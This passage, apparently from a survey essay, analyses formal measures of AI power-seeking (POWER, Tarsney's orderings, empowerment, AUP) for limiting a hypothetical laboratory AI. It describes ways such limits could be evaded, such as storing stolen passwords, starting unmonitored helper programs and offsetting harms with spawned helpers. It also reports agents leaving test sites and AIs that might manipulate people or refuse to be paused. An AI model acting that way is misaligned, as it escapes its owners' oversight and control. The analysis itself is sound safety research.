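Here *s* is the present state and *γ* is the discount rate, between 0 and 1. *R* is a reward function drawn at random from a distribution that the designers choose. *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s*, and *V*(*s*) is the optimal value of *s* under *R*. E is the average over the distribution.

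Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward the agent cannot affect. The remaining steps have weights *γ*, *γ*² and so on, which add up to *γ*/(1 − *γ*), and multiplying by (1 − *γ*)/*γ* makes this total 1. POWER is therefore the best average reward per step the agent could get from the next step onwards, with earlier steps counting for more, averaged over goals.

### Worked values for uniform rewards

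Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A system that has shut down permanently receives the shutdown state's reward forever. That reward is 1/2 on average, so the shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2 at any discount rate.

If the system can move to either of two states at the next step and stay there, it will pick the one with the higher reward. The larger of two rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 averages 2/3, so the POWER is 2/3. With *n* states to choose from, the chance that every reward is below some number *x* is *x*ⁿ. The average of the largest reward is 1 minus the area under *x*ⁿ between 0 and 1, which is 1 − 1/(*n* + 1), or *n*/(*n* + 1).

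An option that the system can use only part of the time adds less POWER. Suppose the system can leave an oven cold for as long as it likes, but has to let it cool for an hour after each hour of heating. Even if heating has the higher reward, the system can collect it only every other hour. With *γ* at 0.9, the POWER of the cold-oven state is about 0.59, compared with 1/2 for a single permanent state and 2/3 for a free choice between two.

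Under uniform rewards, POWER never exceeds 1, and each new option adds less than the one before. Going from one option to two adds 0.17, while going from ten to a hundred adds 0.08. A rule that allowed any increase below 0.1 would therefore not limit a system that could already choose freely among ten options.

Turner and colleagues define one action as seeking more POWER than another if the states it leads to have, on average, at least as much POWER. For example, keeping two outcomes available seeks more POWER than shutting down, because it leads to an average POWER of 2/3 rather than 1/2.

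### When optimal agents keep their options open

Their theorems describe what is optimal for most reward functions. Any reward function can be turned into others by reassigning its numbers among the states. A claim holds for "most" reward functions if, whichever one we start from, at least as many of the possible reassignments support the claim as oppose it.

Suppose the laboratory system can permanently shut down, keep a water bath at 40 degrees, or keep it at 60 degrees, and ranks these options only by their long-run average reward. The rewards are 3, 1 and 0 respectively, so it prefers to shut down. The three numbers can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways. Shutting down gets the 3 in only two of them, and staying on is better in the other four. With 99 temperatures to choose from, shutting down would be best in only 1 per cent of the reassignments.

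The general argument is similar. Whenever a reward function favours shutting down, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the other outcomes gives a function that favours staying on. Different functions remain different after the swap, so the functions that favour shutting down can never outnumber those that favour staying on.

The theorems need several conditions:

- The world has a finite number of states and actions, the agent always knows which state it is in, and it follows an optimal policy.
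- The options that follow one action contain a copy of the options that follow the other, once some of the states have swapped labels.
- For the claim about which action tends to be optimal, the agent cannot reach the states that follow either action by some other route.

When these conditions hold, most reward functions favour the action that leaves more options, and that action also tends to seek more POWER. A further theorem has looser requirements but covers only agents that maximise their long-run average reward. It implies that these agents tend to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions make it optimal for such an agent not to walk straight into a ghost, even though most of those functions look nothing like the game's own score.

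Seeking POWER is not always optimal, though. Turner and colleagues describe a small world in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The second action is still best for two thirds of reward functions, because going through the more powerful state would be a detour.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" acknowledges that real agents usually see only part of their surroundings and that trained policies are rarely optimal. It conjectures that very patient agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and it states that its results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

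### The choice of distribution

POWER is value-neutral, but a state's POWER depends heavily on the distribution of reward functions. Turner and colleagues note that the shutdown state has the highest POWER if the distribution consists of a single reward function that gives 1 for being shut down and 0 for everything else. Under a rule against gaining POWER that used this distribution, switching off would count as a gain.

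Counting reassignments avoids choosing one distribution, but it gives every reassignment equal weight. Thorstad objects that the count is therefore little evidence of how a particular agent will behave. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would make him a robber, but he could not easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more reassignments that favour crime without making him more likely to commit one. He also points out that if designers replace the single shutdown state with a large enough network of harmless states, more reassignments will favour entering that network than staying on.

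The objection about behaviour is weaker against a limit than against a forecast, which depends on the reward functions real agents will have. A limit only requires a number that goes up when the system gains the kind of ability its owners want to restrict.

### Tarsney's orderings

Tarsney avoids choosing a distribution by asking what holds for every reasonable one. He models decisions as a tree that branches at each choice by the agent and each chance event, and ends in final outcomes. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, meaning a probability for each outcome. For example, one way of running the synthesis might give a 90 per cent chance of a pure batch and a 10 per cent chance of none. An agent has more power when it can choose from more lotteries.

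A utility function gives each final outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the agent chooses the lottery with the highest expected utility. Tarsney draws the utility function at random, with only three conditions. The draw must not favour any outcome in advance, rule out any range of utility functions, or have any chance of producing an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. He then compares options in several ways and proves how an agent with random goals would choose between them.

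| Ordering | Option A gives more power than option B if | What an agent with random goals does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B does, and others too | It is more likely to choose A |
| Interiority | A extends B's lotteries in every direction | It is almost certain to choose A |
| Permuted inclusion | A offers every lottery that B does, and others too, once some outcomes have swapped labels | It is at least as likely to choose A |
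| Permuted interiority | A extends B's lotteries in every direction, once some outcomes have swapped labels | It is more likely to choose A |

The result for inclusion holds because extra options cannot lower the best attainable value, and for some goals one of the additional lotteries will be better than all the others. Interiority gives a stronger result because the agent can always improve on the best lottery in the smaller set by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Tarsney suggests that survival and information usually increase power at least in the sense of inclusion. Money, energy and computing power may increase it in the sense of interiority, although he admits that this idealises them.

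Permuted inclusion gives a weaker result because the additional lotteries may be no use to anyone. In his example, a fixed option gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). A flexible option lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 turns the fixed lottery into one of the flexible ones, so the flexible option gives more power. But every agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 takes the fixed option, and every agent with the opposite preference takes the flexible one, so the two options are equally likely to be chosen.

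### Options that no ordering can rank

Tarsney also proves that no ranking that compares every pair of options could predict even which option in each pair a random agent is more likely to choose. In a laboratory version of his proof, a supplier will send one of four catalysts, and the system can have either a veto or a request. A veto rules out one catalyst and gives the other three a 1/3 chance each of arriving. A request gives the chosen catalyst a 1/2 chance and the others 1/6 each.

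A system that is easy to please might have a utility of 0 for one catalyst and 1 for each of the rest. Its expected utility is 1 with the veto and 5/6 with the request. A system that is hard to please might have a utility of 1 for one catalyst and 0 for the rest. Its expected utility is 1/3 with the veto and 1/2 with the request. Distributions that meet all three of Tarsney's conditions can consist almost entirely of either type, so the conditions do not determine which option a random agent will prefer.

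POWER ranks these options only because the designers have fixed a reward distribution. Under uniform rewards, the veto and the request both have a POWER of exactly 0.6. With three catalysts in the same kind of choice, the veto scores slightly higher (0.625 against 0.6), and with five the request does (0.595 against 0.583). These differences come from the arithmetic of uniform random numbers and are of very little use to the laboratory's owners in deciding which arrangement to worry about.

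### What "do not increase your power" would forbid

Taken literally, this rule forbids almost nothing in Tarsney's framework. The system's strategies already include taking any given action and carrying on from there, so every lottery available after the action was also available before it. The system's own choices can narrow the set of available lotteries, but only a chance event can widen it. The rule therefore has to compare an action with something else the system could have done, usually doing nothing. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) makes this kind of comparison when it penalises changes in how well an agent could pursue a set of other goals.

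If the two options are unranked, the designers have to decide whether to allow the action. If they allow unranked actions, the rule is easy to get around. Suppose the system logs in to every machine the supplier owns and also pours away a beaker of distilled water. It has gained thousands of possible outcomes, but it can no longer reach the one in which the beaker stays full, so inclusion does not rank this as more power than doing nothing. Permuted inclusion may close this gap, because the thousands of new outcomes could include a relabelled copy of every outcome the system could reach before. But it does so by treating all outcomes as interchangeable.

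If the designers instead forbid unranked actions, the system can hardly do anything. Even heating the flask is unranked, because it uses up reagent that the system could have used for something else. Tarsney himself expects that inclusion and interiority will rarely if ever rank the options a real agent faces, since most choices involve such trade-offs.

The rule is clearest for absolute power. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, so inclusion ranks its position above every other. A ban on getting close to absolute power would therefore rarely leave a case undecided, but the laboratory system could steal a great many passwords before the ban applied.

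### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005, and it doesn't use goals at all. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, describe it as a measure of how much an agent can reliably and perceptibly influence the world. It treats the world as a communication channel. The agent sends a signal by acting and receives it later through its sensors, and empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the most information that it can carry:

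empowerment = max Σ *p*(*a*) *p*(*o*|*a*) log₂[*p*(*o*|*a*)/*p*(*o*)].

*a* is an action or sequence of actions, *o* is what the agent later observes, *p*(*o*|*a*) is the probability of that observation after that action, and *p*(*o*) is its overall probability. The sum is over every combination of action and observation, and the maximum is over all probability distributions *p*(*a*) over actions. The result is in bits.

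*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) notes that in a deterministic environment, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can produce. A heater with four settings that produce four different thermometer readings gives the laboratory system log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the thermometer can't distinguish the two hottest settings, there are three possible readings and empowerment falls to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. If the thermometer is broken and every setting produces the same reading, empowerment is zero, even though the heater still works.

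Randomness in outcomes also lowers the figure. Suppose the system can signal a valve to open or stay closed, but the signal to open works only half the time. A reliable valve would give 1 bit. This one gives 0.32 bits, which the system achieves by sending the signal to open two fifths of the time.

Unlike POWER, empowerment has no fixed maximum. Going from ten distinguishable outcomes to a hundred adds 3.3 bits, so a cap on empowerment would still restrict a system that already had many options.

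Salge and colleagues say the formula can treat money in a bank account, social status among chimpanzees and sugar around a bacterium in the same way. This makes it attractive for measuring institutional resources, because the system needs no concept of money to calculate how many more outcomes it could produce with a larger balance. The system still needs an accurate model of what happens when it sends a payment.

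### Where empowerment gives the wrong verdict

Turner and colleagues criticise the usual definition of empowerment because it considers only a single moment a fixed number of steps ahead. They describe a state whose empowerment depends on whether that number is odd or even, so it has no stable long-run value.

They also compare two states that have the same empowerment but give different amounts of control. In laboratory terms, suppose the system chooses one of two solvents today and tomorrow makes one of two products, which it then keeps permanently. In the first laboratory, each solvent leads to a particular product. In the second, the system can choose either product after either solvent. Both laboratories allow two possible observations today and two tomorrow, so empowerment is 1 bit at both horizons. But only the second always lets the system have both the solvent and the product it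 prefers. So with uniform rewards and *γ* at 0.5, POWER is higher in the second laboratory (about 0.67) than in the first (about 0.62).

Counting whole sequences of events would fix this example. The first laboratory has two possible sequences, which gives 1 bit, and the second has four, which gives 2 bits. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) define empowerment over sequences in this way and find a different fault. Empowerment can be very high because an agent controls many things that matter to no goal. A control panel with 1,000 display colours gives about 10 bits, while one with two buttons that each achieve something useful gives 1 bit.

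One paper compares empowerment with a measure based on how likely a person would be to attain each goal in a chosen list. In simulations of random one-step worlds, the two scores were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time. The attainment measure would give the colour panel no credit, but it requires someone to write the list of goals.

### Estimating empowerment in language-model agents

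An agent that reads web pages has too many possible observations to count. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) instead estimates "effective empowerment", which measures how much better one can predict the agent's situation at a random later moment in its run by knowing what it does now. Effective empowerment is based on what the agent actually does, whereas ordinary empowerment is based on the most it could do.

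EELMA turns the text of observations and actions into lists of numbers. It then trains neural networks to pick out the real future of a run from the futures of other runs, once given the agent's action and once without it. The difference between the two scores is the estimate of the agent's power, in bits. The method uses no information about goals or rewards.

Song and colleagues tested EELMA in two simple text games where they could also calculate the true values. Its estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with those values, where 1 would mean that both put everything in the same order. When a language model paraphrased the descriptions of a grid game, EELMA was also more accurate than a method that counted each wording as a different state, with a typical error of 0.05 bits compared with 0.30.

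They then tested four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of real websites. On three of its four types of site, agents with higher empowerment also earned more reward, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The shopping sites showed no such relationship, and across all 16 combinations of model and site the correlation was only 0.39. The reward favours quick success, so it does not measure only how many tasks an agent completes. On the Reddit copy, o3 completed slightly more tasks than GPT-4o but had lower empowerment, at 0.39 bits compared with 0.71.

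The empowerment estimate does not always track ability. A Qwen model did badly on the Reddit tasks but had fairly high empowerment, because in 40 per cent of its runs it left the test site for real websites. In a customer-service test, small models invented invalid commands and received a variety of error messages, which raised their scores above those of a better model. Song and colleagues count both cases as failures because they want to measure ability. The laboratory's owners might want an alarm when an agent leaves for outside websites, but not when it receives varied error messages.

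One experiment resembles act (c), in which the laboratory system stores a supplier's password. Song and colleagues changed a shop's administration site so that an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and type them in. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, logged in on 137 of 182 runs, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini never did. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.27 bits when the agent typed valid login details and −0.09 when it typed invalid ones. (True empowerment can't be negative, and the minus sign comes from the approximation.) The estimate was therefore higher when the agent gained access, although the method was given no definition of a login.

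However, the comparison was between working and non-working login details, not authorised and unauthorised ones, and the task required the agent to log in. The scores also apply to the moment of typing, so they don't cover an agent that copies a password and keeps it for later. Song and colleagues add that empowerment does not capture indirect influence over what other agents believe and decide.

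### The five acts under the three measures

The table compares doing each act with not doing it. It uses POWER with uniform rewards, inclusion (the simplest of Tarsney's orderings), and ordinary empowerment.

| Act | POWER | Inclusion | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Draws far more electricity | No gain, and a loss if the supply is limited | Equal, or less power if the supply is limited | No gain, and a loss if the supply is limited |
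| (b) Orders extra reagent on account | Little change if the system can easily order and return it | Usually unranked, because it uses up credit | Rises if the horizon is shorter than the delivery time |
| (c) Stores a supplier's password | No change if the system is assumed to know everything | More power | Rises if the calculation uses only what the system knows |
| (d) Starts a helper program elsewhere | Rises if the helper does what the system wants | More power if the system could still do everything it could before | Rises if the system can observe what the helper does |
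| (e) Spoils a shared stock | Falls | Less power | Falls |

None of the measures would limit (a), because electricity the system has already used gives it no further options. Limiting (a) still requires a hard budget.

The result for (b) follows from a theorem of Turner and colleagues. If an agent can go back and forth between two states in one step each, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − *γ*. For a patient agent with *γ* at 0.99, that is 0.01. Being able to order a drum at any time therefore gives the agent almost as much POWER as having it on the shelf, so placing the order would barely change its POWER, even if the owners objected to the expense.

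The odd result for (c) arises because POWER assumes that the agent follows an optimal policy, and one of the available policies is to type exactly the right characters, whether or not the system has ever seen the password. Turner and colleagues recognise this problem. They note that under some policy their reader picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be wrong to say that the reader has the power to win. They therefore also define a version of POWER that uses only the policies an agent would actually come up with. In one of their examples, with uniform rewards, this version of POWER is 1/2 for an agent that acts at random, 3/4 once it has found three of the five final states, and 5/6 when it knows how to reach all five. Storing the password would raise this version of POWER by the same amount whether the supplier had issued the password to the system or the system had stolen it.

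In (d), empowerment depends on what the system can observe, so a helper that works for months, however much it does, adds nothing to it unless it sends back reports. This is a serious gap, since the owners may most want to prevent programs that nobody is monitoring.

All three measures count (e) as a loss of power, so a rule against gaining power would allow it. Turner and colleagues give a similar example of a robot in a room with a vase. Most goals favour not breaking the vase immediately, because an intact vase leaves the robot more options. Likewise, the laboratory system has some reason to leave the shared stock alone, but only as long as it might have a use for the stock.

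## How power measures depend on the description of the world and on whose power counts

To calculate POWER for the laboratory system, designers must list the possible outcomes and decide whose power to measure. Drawing goals at random doesn't determine either choice, and a different choice of outcomes or agents can reverse the result.

### Three lamps in room A

Suppose the system can move permanently into one of two rooms. Room A leads to one outcome, and room B leads to two because the system can leave a fan on or off. With uniform rewards, POWER is 1/2 for room A and 2/3 for room B, so the system seeks more power by moving into room B.

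The designers then learn that room A contains three lamps and that the system can choose which one is lit. They add this to their description, so room A now leads to three outcomes and has a POWER of 3/4. Moving into room A now counts as seeking more power, although neither room has changed.

The other numerical measures reverse too. One of them, which Tarsney considers, takes each possible set of outcomes, finds the highest probability with which the agent could bring about an outcome in that set, and averages these probabilities.

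| Measure | Lamps ignored: room A | Lamps ignored: room B | Lamps included: room A | Lamps included: room B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POWER | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Share of reassigned rewards that favour the room | 1/3 | 2/3 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| Empowerment | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1.58 bits | 1 bit |
| Tarsney's average over sets of outcomes | 1/2 | 3/4 | 7/8 | 3/4 |

Inclusion doesn't reverse, but only because it never ranks the two rooms. Neither room offers the other's outcomes.

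Adding more detail doesn't settle the matter. If the fan has ten settings, room B rises to 10/11, but if the lamps have dimmers, counting their settings could raise room A's score too. But detail raises the score only where the system controls it. If the lamps came on at random, room A would still have a POWER of 1/2.

### Rewards that depend on a few features

Turner later gave up the assumption that every state has its own reward. Designers usually reward a few observable things, such as points in a game. In one of his examples, an agent on a small grid can go left, where it can reach only a triangle, or right, where it can reach a circle or a star. If the reward depends only on the shape, at least two thirds of the ways of reassigning the weights among the shapes favour going right. With a separate reward for every state, his earlier theorems guaranteed only half.

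The choice of features can also weaken the tendency to favour survival. Suppose the reward depends only on whether the agent is alive or dead. Swapping the two weights turns any preference for survival into a preference for death, so the two preferences are equally common. If every state had its own reward, preferences for survival might have outnumbered preferences for death by 1,000 to 1.

In another example, the reward is a weighted sum of the agent's horizontal and vertical coordinates. Going left leads to squares where neither coordinate is positive, and going right leads to squares where neither is negative. If both weights are −1, the agent goes left. Swapping the weights changes nothing, so the theorems don't predict any tendency.

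The most extreme case is an agent that cares about its own actions. Suppose the laboratory system presses one of two buttons three times, and its first press determines whether it shuts down. Four of the eight possible sequences of presses begin with shutdown, so if every sequence has its own reward, half of the reassignments favour shutting down. If rewards instead depend only on what the system observes, four fifths of the reassignments favour staying on, because shutdown always looks the same while staying on can produce four different sequences of observations. Turner concludes that instrumental convergence disappears for agents whose goals cover actions as well as observations, but is strong for agents whose goals cover observations alone.

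In 2023 Turner added a note calling this analysis technically correct but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He had come to think that rewards shape a system's behaviour during training and do not specify its goals. That makes the theorems less useful for predicting what a trained system will do. This objection matters less for setting a limit, since designers can calculate POWER whether or not the system has any of the goals used in the calculation. But they still have to choose which features describe the world, and a designer who includes "the supplier still has stock" and leaves out "which lamp is lit" is probably thinking about what people need.

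### Random desires and finer outcomes

The same problem comes up in philosophy. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are sampled at random from all possible desires. Gallow assumes that no outcome is likelier than another to satisfy Sia, that Sia's satisfaction is as likely to be above the average by a given amount as below it, and that how much Sia likes one outcome is no evidence of how much it likes the others. Given any two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either.

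When there are three or more acts to choose from, some can still be more likely than others to be the best. If Sia's desires for all outcomes follow the same bell curve, acts that leave less to chance are more likely to be the best. An act with many possible results averages her desires over them, so its expected value tends to be close to the middle. Gallow also finds biases towards keeping one's desires unchanged and towards acts that allow more choices later, but no general bias towards survival, resources or better technology.

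Gallow distinguishes "small world" decisions, in which different acts can lead to the same outcome, from "grand world" decisions, in which they can't, because the outcome includes which act the agent chose. Suppose the laboratory system can order one of three catalysts by name, or a mystery box containing one of them at random. If only the catalyst matters, then whatever the system's goal, the box is never better than ordering its favourite. If "catalyst 1 from the mystery box" is a different outcome from "catalyst 1 ordered by name", a system that likes surprises could prefer the box. In that case, with desires drawn from a bell curve, the box would be the best choice about 19 per cent of the time.

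Gallow thinks that real decisions are grand world decisions. An agent that wants to calculate the digits of π might not want to stop to gather resources, and a model shouldn't exclude that preference. But if every outcome records the action that led to it, two different actions never lead to the same outcome, so neither can offer everything that the other does. Tarsney's inclusion ordering then can't rank any pair of different actions.

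One objection to Gallow is that comparing acts in pairs overlooks how instrumental convergence works. Either of two complete plans may be equally likely to be the better one, yet most of the best plans could still begin with improving technology, if that makes many more plans possible. This seems right, but it depends on counting plans, and the number of plans depends on how finely we describe them.

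### Counting freedoms and counting votes

Economists ran into this difficulty when they tried to measure freedom of choice. In 1990 Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu asked how to rank sets of options by the freedom they offer, without using anybody's preferences. They proposed three axioms:

1. Any two sets with only one option each offer the same freedom.
2. A set of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
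3. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

The only ranking that satisfies all three axioms orders sets by their number of options. Under the first axiom, {*a*}, the set that contains only *a*, ranks equally with {*c*}, so under the third, {*a*, *b*} ranks equally with {*c*, *b*}. Repeating this step shows that any two sets of the same size rank equally, and under the second axiom larger sets rank higher. POWER with uniform rewards gives the same ranking when each option is a permanent outcome, because its value for *n* options is *n*/(*n* + 1), which increases with *n*.

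Pattanaik and Xu recognised that measuring freedom by counting options leads to odd results. By this measure, a traveller who can go by train or blue car has as much freedom as one who can go by blue car or red car. Most people would say the first traveller has more freedom, because the two cars are nearly the same option. The lamps in room A are near-duplicates in the same way. A measure could give less weight to similar options, but any two things are similar in some respects and different in others, so somebody has to decide which respects count.

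The philosopher Charles Taylor argued in 1979 that this decision requires a judgement about what matters. He compared Britain with communist Albania, which had banned religion but probably had far fewer traffic lights per person. Traffic lights stop people many times a day, while many people worship once a week or not at all. If freedom were measured by counting the acts a government prevents, Albania might therefore be the freer country. Taylor thought this was absurd because religion is much more important to people than crossing a junction without delay.

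Ian Carter defends a value-neutral measure in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999). He argues that freedom has value apart from the particular things it lets us do, partly because we don't know what we will want later. This is close to the argument for averaging over random goals. So that the measure doesn't depend on how anyone describes the options, he proposes dividing space and time into equal units and measuring how much physical movement is open to a person, including which actions they can combine.

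Carter's approach would settle the comparison between the two rooms, because lamps and fan blades have definite sizes. But for the laboratory, it has the same weakness as limits on displaced mass. Being free to put a lorryload of gravel anywhere in the yard would probably count as more power than being able to log in to the supplier's computers.

Political scientists who measure voting power also average over random behaviour. The Banzhaf index, named after the lawyer John Banzhaf, is the chance that one person's vote decides the result if everyone else votes by tossing a fair coin. Suppose three shareholders own 50, 49 and 1 per cent of a company, and a motion needs 51 per cent. The largest shareholder's vote decides the result in three quarters of cases. The other two each decide it in a quarter, although the second owns 49 times as much as the third.

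People don't vote at random, and measured power changes when their votes are related. If the two largest shareholders always oppose each other and the third still votes at random, the one with 1 per cent is decisive in half the cases and the one with 49 per cent in only a quarter. Andrew Gelman and colleagues found that the coin-tossing assumption fitted real elections badly. Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover, who defend indices based on that assumption, reply that the indices are meant to describe the voting rules, not the voters. Designers could similarly defend POWER as a description of the system's position, not a forecast of its behaviour. But voting rules specify who the voters are and what counts as passing a motion, whereas nobody has specified the outcomes for a laboratory.

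### Three replies

Turner and colleagues respond to the worry about distributions by proving results that hold for most reassignments of the rewards. This doesn't help with the lamps, because reassigning rewards only moves them among a fixed set of outcomes, and changing that set changes which room most reassignments favour.

A more promising reply is that some descriptions are better than others for reasons unrelated to human values. A system that has to predict the future efficiently would ignore which lamp is lit if nothing else depended on it. It would distinguish the supplier's password from other strings of the same length, because typing the password changes what happens next. Designers could calculate POWER using only the distinctions that the predictor needs.

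The owners would still have to choose what the predictor forecasts and how far ahead. A predictor needs information about the lamps if it has to forecast the reading of a light sensor or the quality of a light-sensitive reagent on the shelf below. If it has to forecast only temperatures and masses inside the laboratory, it can leave out a debt to the supplier until deliveries stop. The owners would have to make these choices with their own concerns in mind.

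Designers could also use several descriptions and act only on the rankings that all of them share. With uniform rewards, for example, all descriptions agree that staying on never has less POWER than permanent shutdown. No state can have a POWER below 1/2, and permanent shutdown has exactly 1/2 at any level of detail because the system no longer controls any of the details. But the two rooms would remain unranked, and the designers would again have to decide whether to allow unranked actions.

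### When the system's power is constant and others lose theirs

The measures so far concern what the system itself can do. People often worry more about power over others, meaning the ability to determine what others can do. A system can gain or use this power without any change in its own POWER.

Suppose a neighbouring team can run its furnace hot or cold, and the laboratory system can lock the controls. The designers describe the system's world only by whether the lock is on. The system can switch the lock at any time, so with uniform rewards its POWER is 2/3 whether the lock is on or off. The neighbours' POWER is 2/3 when the lock is off and 1/2 when it is on, assuming the system leaves it on. A rule against the system gaining POWER would therefore allow it to lock the controls.

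Gaining power doesn't always reduce other people's power. In an example from Tarsney, friends ordering pizza are so deferential that they would all accept any topping one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the order, in his sense, at the same time. Tarsney expects one person's power to come at least partly at the expense of others' when people want different things and won't give way. Gallow adds that if we define power as the ability to pursue one's own ends, Sia's power and humanity's need not compete.

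In Gans's economic model, by contrast, power is always relative. Every agent has a strength, and a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one holds. If every agent became twice as strong, nobody could take anything new. A cap on the AI's strength in this model would have to depend on the strength of the people around it.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, include effects on others directly in an agent's reward. They assume that the agent has a list of value functions, each of which says how well some other agent could do from each possible state, and a probability for each. When the agent finishes its task in state *s*′, it receives an additional reward proportional to

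Σ P(*V*) *V*(*s*′),

the average of those values. A "caring coefficient" determines how much this counts against the agent's own reward. In one of their examples, an agent that carries a tool around all day after it has finished with it prevents others from working, and a caring agent would weigh the trouble of returning it.

An average can stay the same even when one team loses, if another gains. Suppose two other teams could each expect a value of 10 before the job, and the system leaves one with 4 and the other with 16. The average is still 10. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also describe a version that ignores gains above the starting level, so the two values count as 4 and 10 and the average falls to 7. Another version uses only the lowest value, 4. They warn that an agent could still cause harm and do just enough good to make up for it, and that some versions give the agent a reason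 never to finish its task.

Measuring other agents' power changes the result for act (e), spoiling the shared stock, because a rule against reducing other teams' power would forbid it. That rule wouldn't forbid act (c), storing a password, because the supplier can still do everything it could before until somebody uses the password.

### Finding other agents without a concept of humans

A rule about other agents' power has to specify which agents count. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues do not fix the number of agents, and they want an agent to consider passive processes such as climate and waterways too. But a value function for a river has to rank the river's states, and a river has no preferences on which to base the ranking.

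Kenton and colleagues, in *Discovering Agents* (2022), suggest a test for agency that doesn't mention humans. A system is an agent if it would adapt its behaviour when its actions had different effects on the world. For example, a mouse on slippery ice can go left or right to reach cheese. If somebody moves the cheese or changes how the ice affects the mouse's movements, a mouse that has learned about the change will choose differently. A stone sliding on the same ice makes no choice that it could adapt. The method looks for this pattern in a causal diagram, where extra "mechanism variables" represent the rules that produce each event, including the rule by which the mouse chooses.

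Most animals and firms are agents by this test. A simple thermostat isn't, because if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, it would keep turning the heater on whenever the room was cold. A thermostat that learned from experience would stop doing this, so it would count as an agent. A person under anaesthetic might not count as one, even though the owners would want a limit to protect that person.

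*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that Kenton and colleagues' test for agents depends on how someone draws the diagram. The test finds an agent when the diagram contains mechanism variables and none when they are missing, although the two diagrams describe essentially the same situation. This problem is much like that of the lamps. The test also assumes that some variables represent what an agent wants, and it gives only a yes or no answer. The paper instead proposes a continuous measure, based on how well one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a goal.

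A continuous measure would avoid an arbitrary line between the two thermostats, but designers would still have to decide how much each agent's power should matter. A chess program's behavior could be easier to predict from its goals than a tired chemist's. A firm and its employees might all count as agents, which would count the same people's interests twice. Helper programs could also count, so if the laboratory system had to preserve the total power of all other agents, it could start 1,000 helpers and use their power to offset what the chemists lost.

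Designers could avoid this by listing the people whose power counts, perhaps by name. Such a list is as value-neutral as a list of account numbers. But to calculate what those people can do, a system also needs a model of what real people would think of doing, because an optimal policy would include guessing any password. That model is the kind of information the designers left out.

### Measuring human power openly

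Some researchers accept this and define their measure in terms of humans. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham propose that an AI should aim to increase human power over the long term. They treat a person's power as the ability to attain a wide variety of possible goals, and combine everyone's power into a total that gives more weight to people who have little. The AI maximises this total "softly", meaning that it chooses better options more often but doesn't always choose the highest-scoring one.

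The proposal keeps part of the idea behind POWER, because the AI doesn't have to know which goals people actually have. The AI does need to know who is human, which goals a human might have and how well people would pursue them. The designers also have to make moral choices, including how much to favour people with little power. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) uses closely related measures and discounts the future separately for people and for the AI. Discounting the future more heavily for people makes the measure favour goals they can attain soon, and doing so for the AI makes it concentrate on people's power in the near future.

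Heitzig and Potham analysed simple situations and ran a learning experiment on a small grid. They think this approach might be safer than maximising an ordinary reward, but they list several less desirable effects. The AI might manipulate what people believe, sometimes refuse to let people pause or destroy it, or take power from some people to give it to others. The power gap between individual people and AI systems might also grow. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* notes that these effects occur only when they increase total human power under the metric, and leaves open whether they are undesirable.

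An AI that refuses to be paused would be a serious problem for the laboratory's owners, whatever it scored on the metric. A system that maximises a measure of human power can have a reason to stay on because it is useful to people, just as a system making a compound has a reason to stay on until it finishes. A system with a detailed model of the people around it can also manipulate them more easily, which was one of Kumar and Garrabrant's reasons for leaving such models out.

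Heitzig and Potham suggest that designers could make people less dependent on the AI by forcing it to assume that, with some small probability at each moment, it will start acting at random or even trying to reduce human power. It would then have a reason to leave people able to manage without it. In the laboratory, such a system might keep the chemists trained to run the synthesis by hand and make sure they could always get into the supplier account themselves. Heitzig and Potham say the approach still needs tests in large, safety-critical settings with real people.

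## Penalties on gaining power and how they fared in experiments

A system needs a model of people to protect their power, but it may not need one to keep its own abilities roughly unchanged. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) encourages the latter by subtracting from the system's task reward a penalty for any change in how well it could pursue a set of other goals.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced AUP as a safeguard against mistaken reward functions. Designers can correct a reward function after they see it go wrong, but the correction comes too late if the system has already broken something that the right reward function depends on. Since nobody can tell the system in advance what the right one is, Turner and colleagues proposed that the system preserve its ability to pursue many different reward functions, hoping that this would usually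 preserve its ability to pursue the right one too.

### The formula and one worked step

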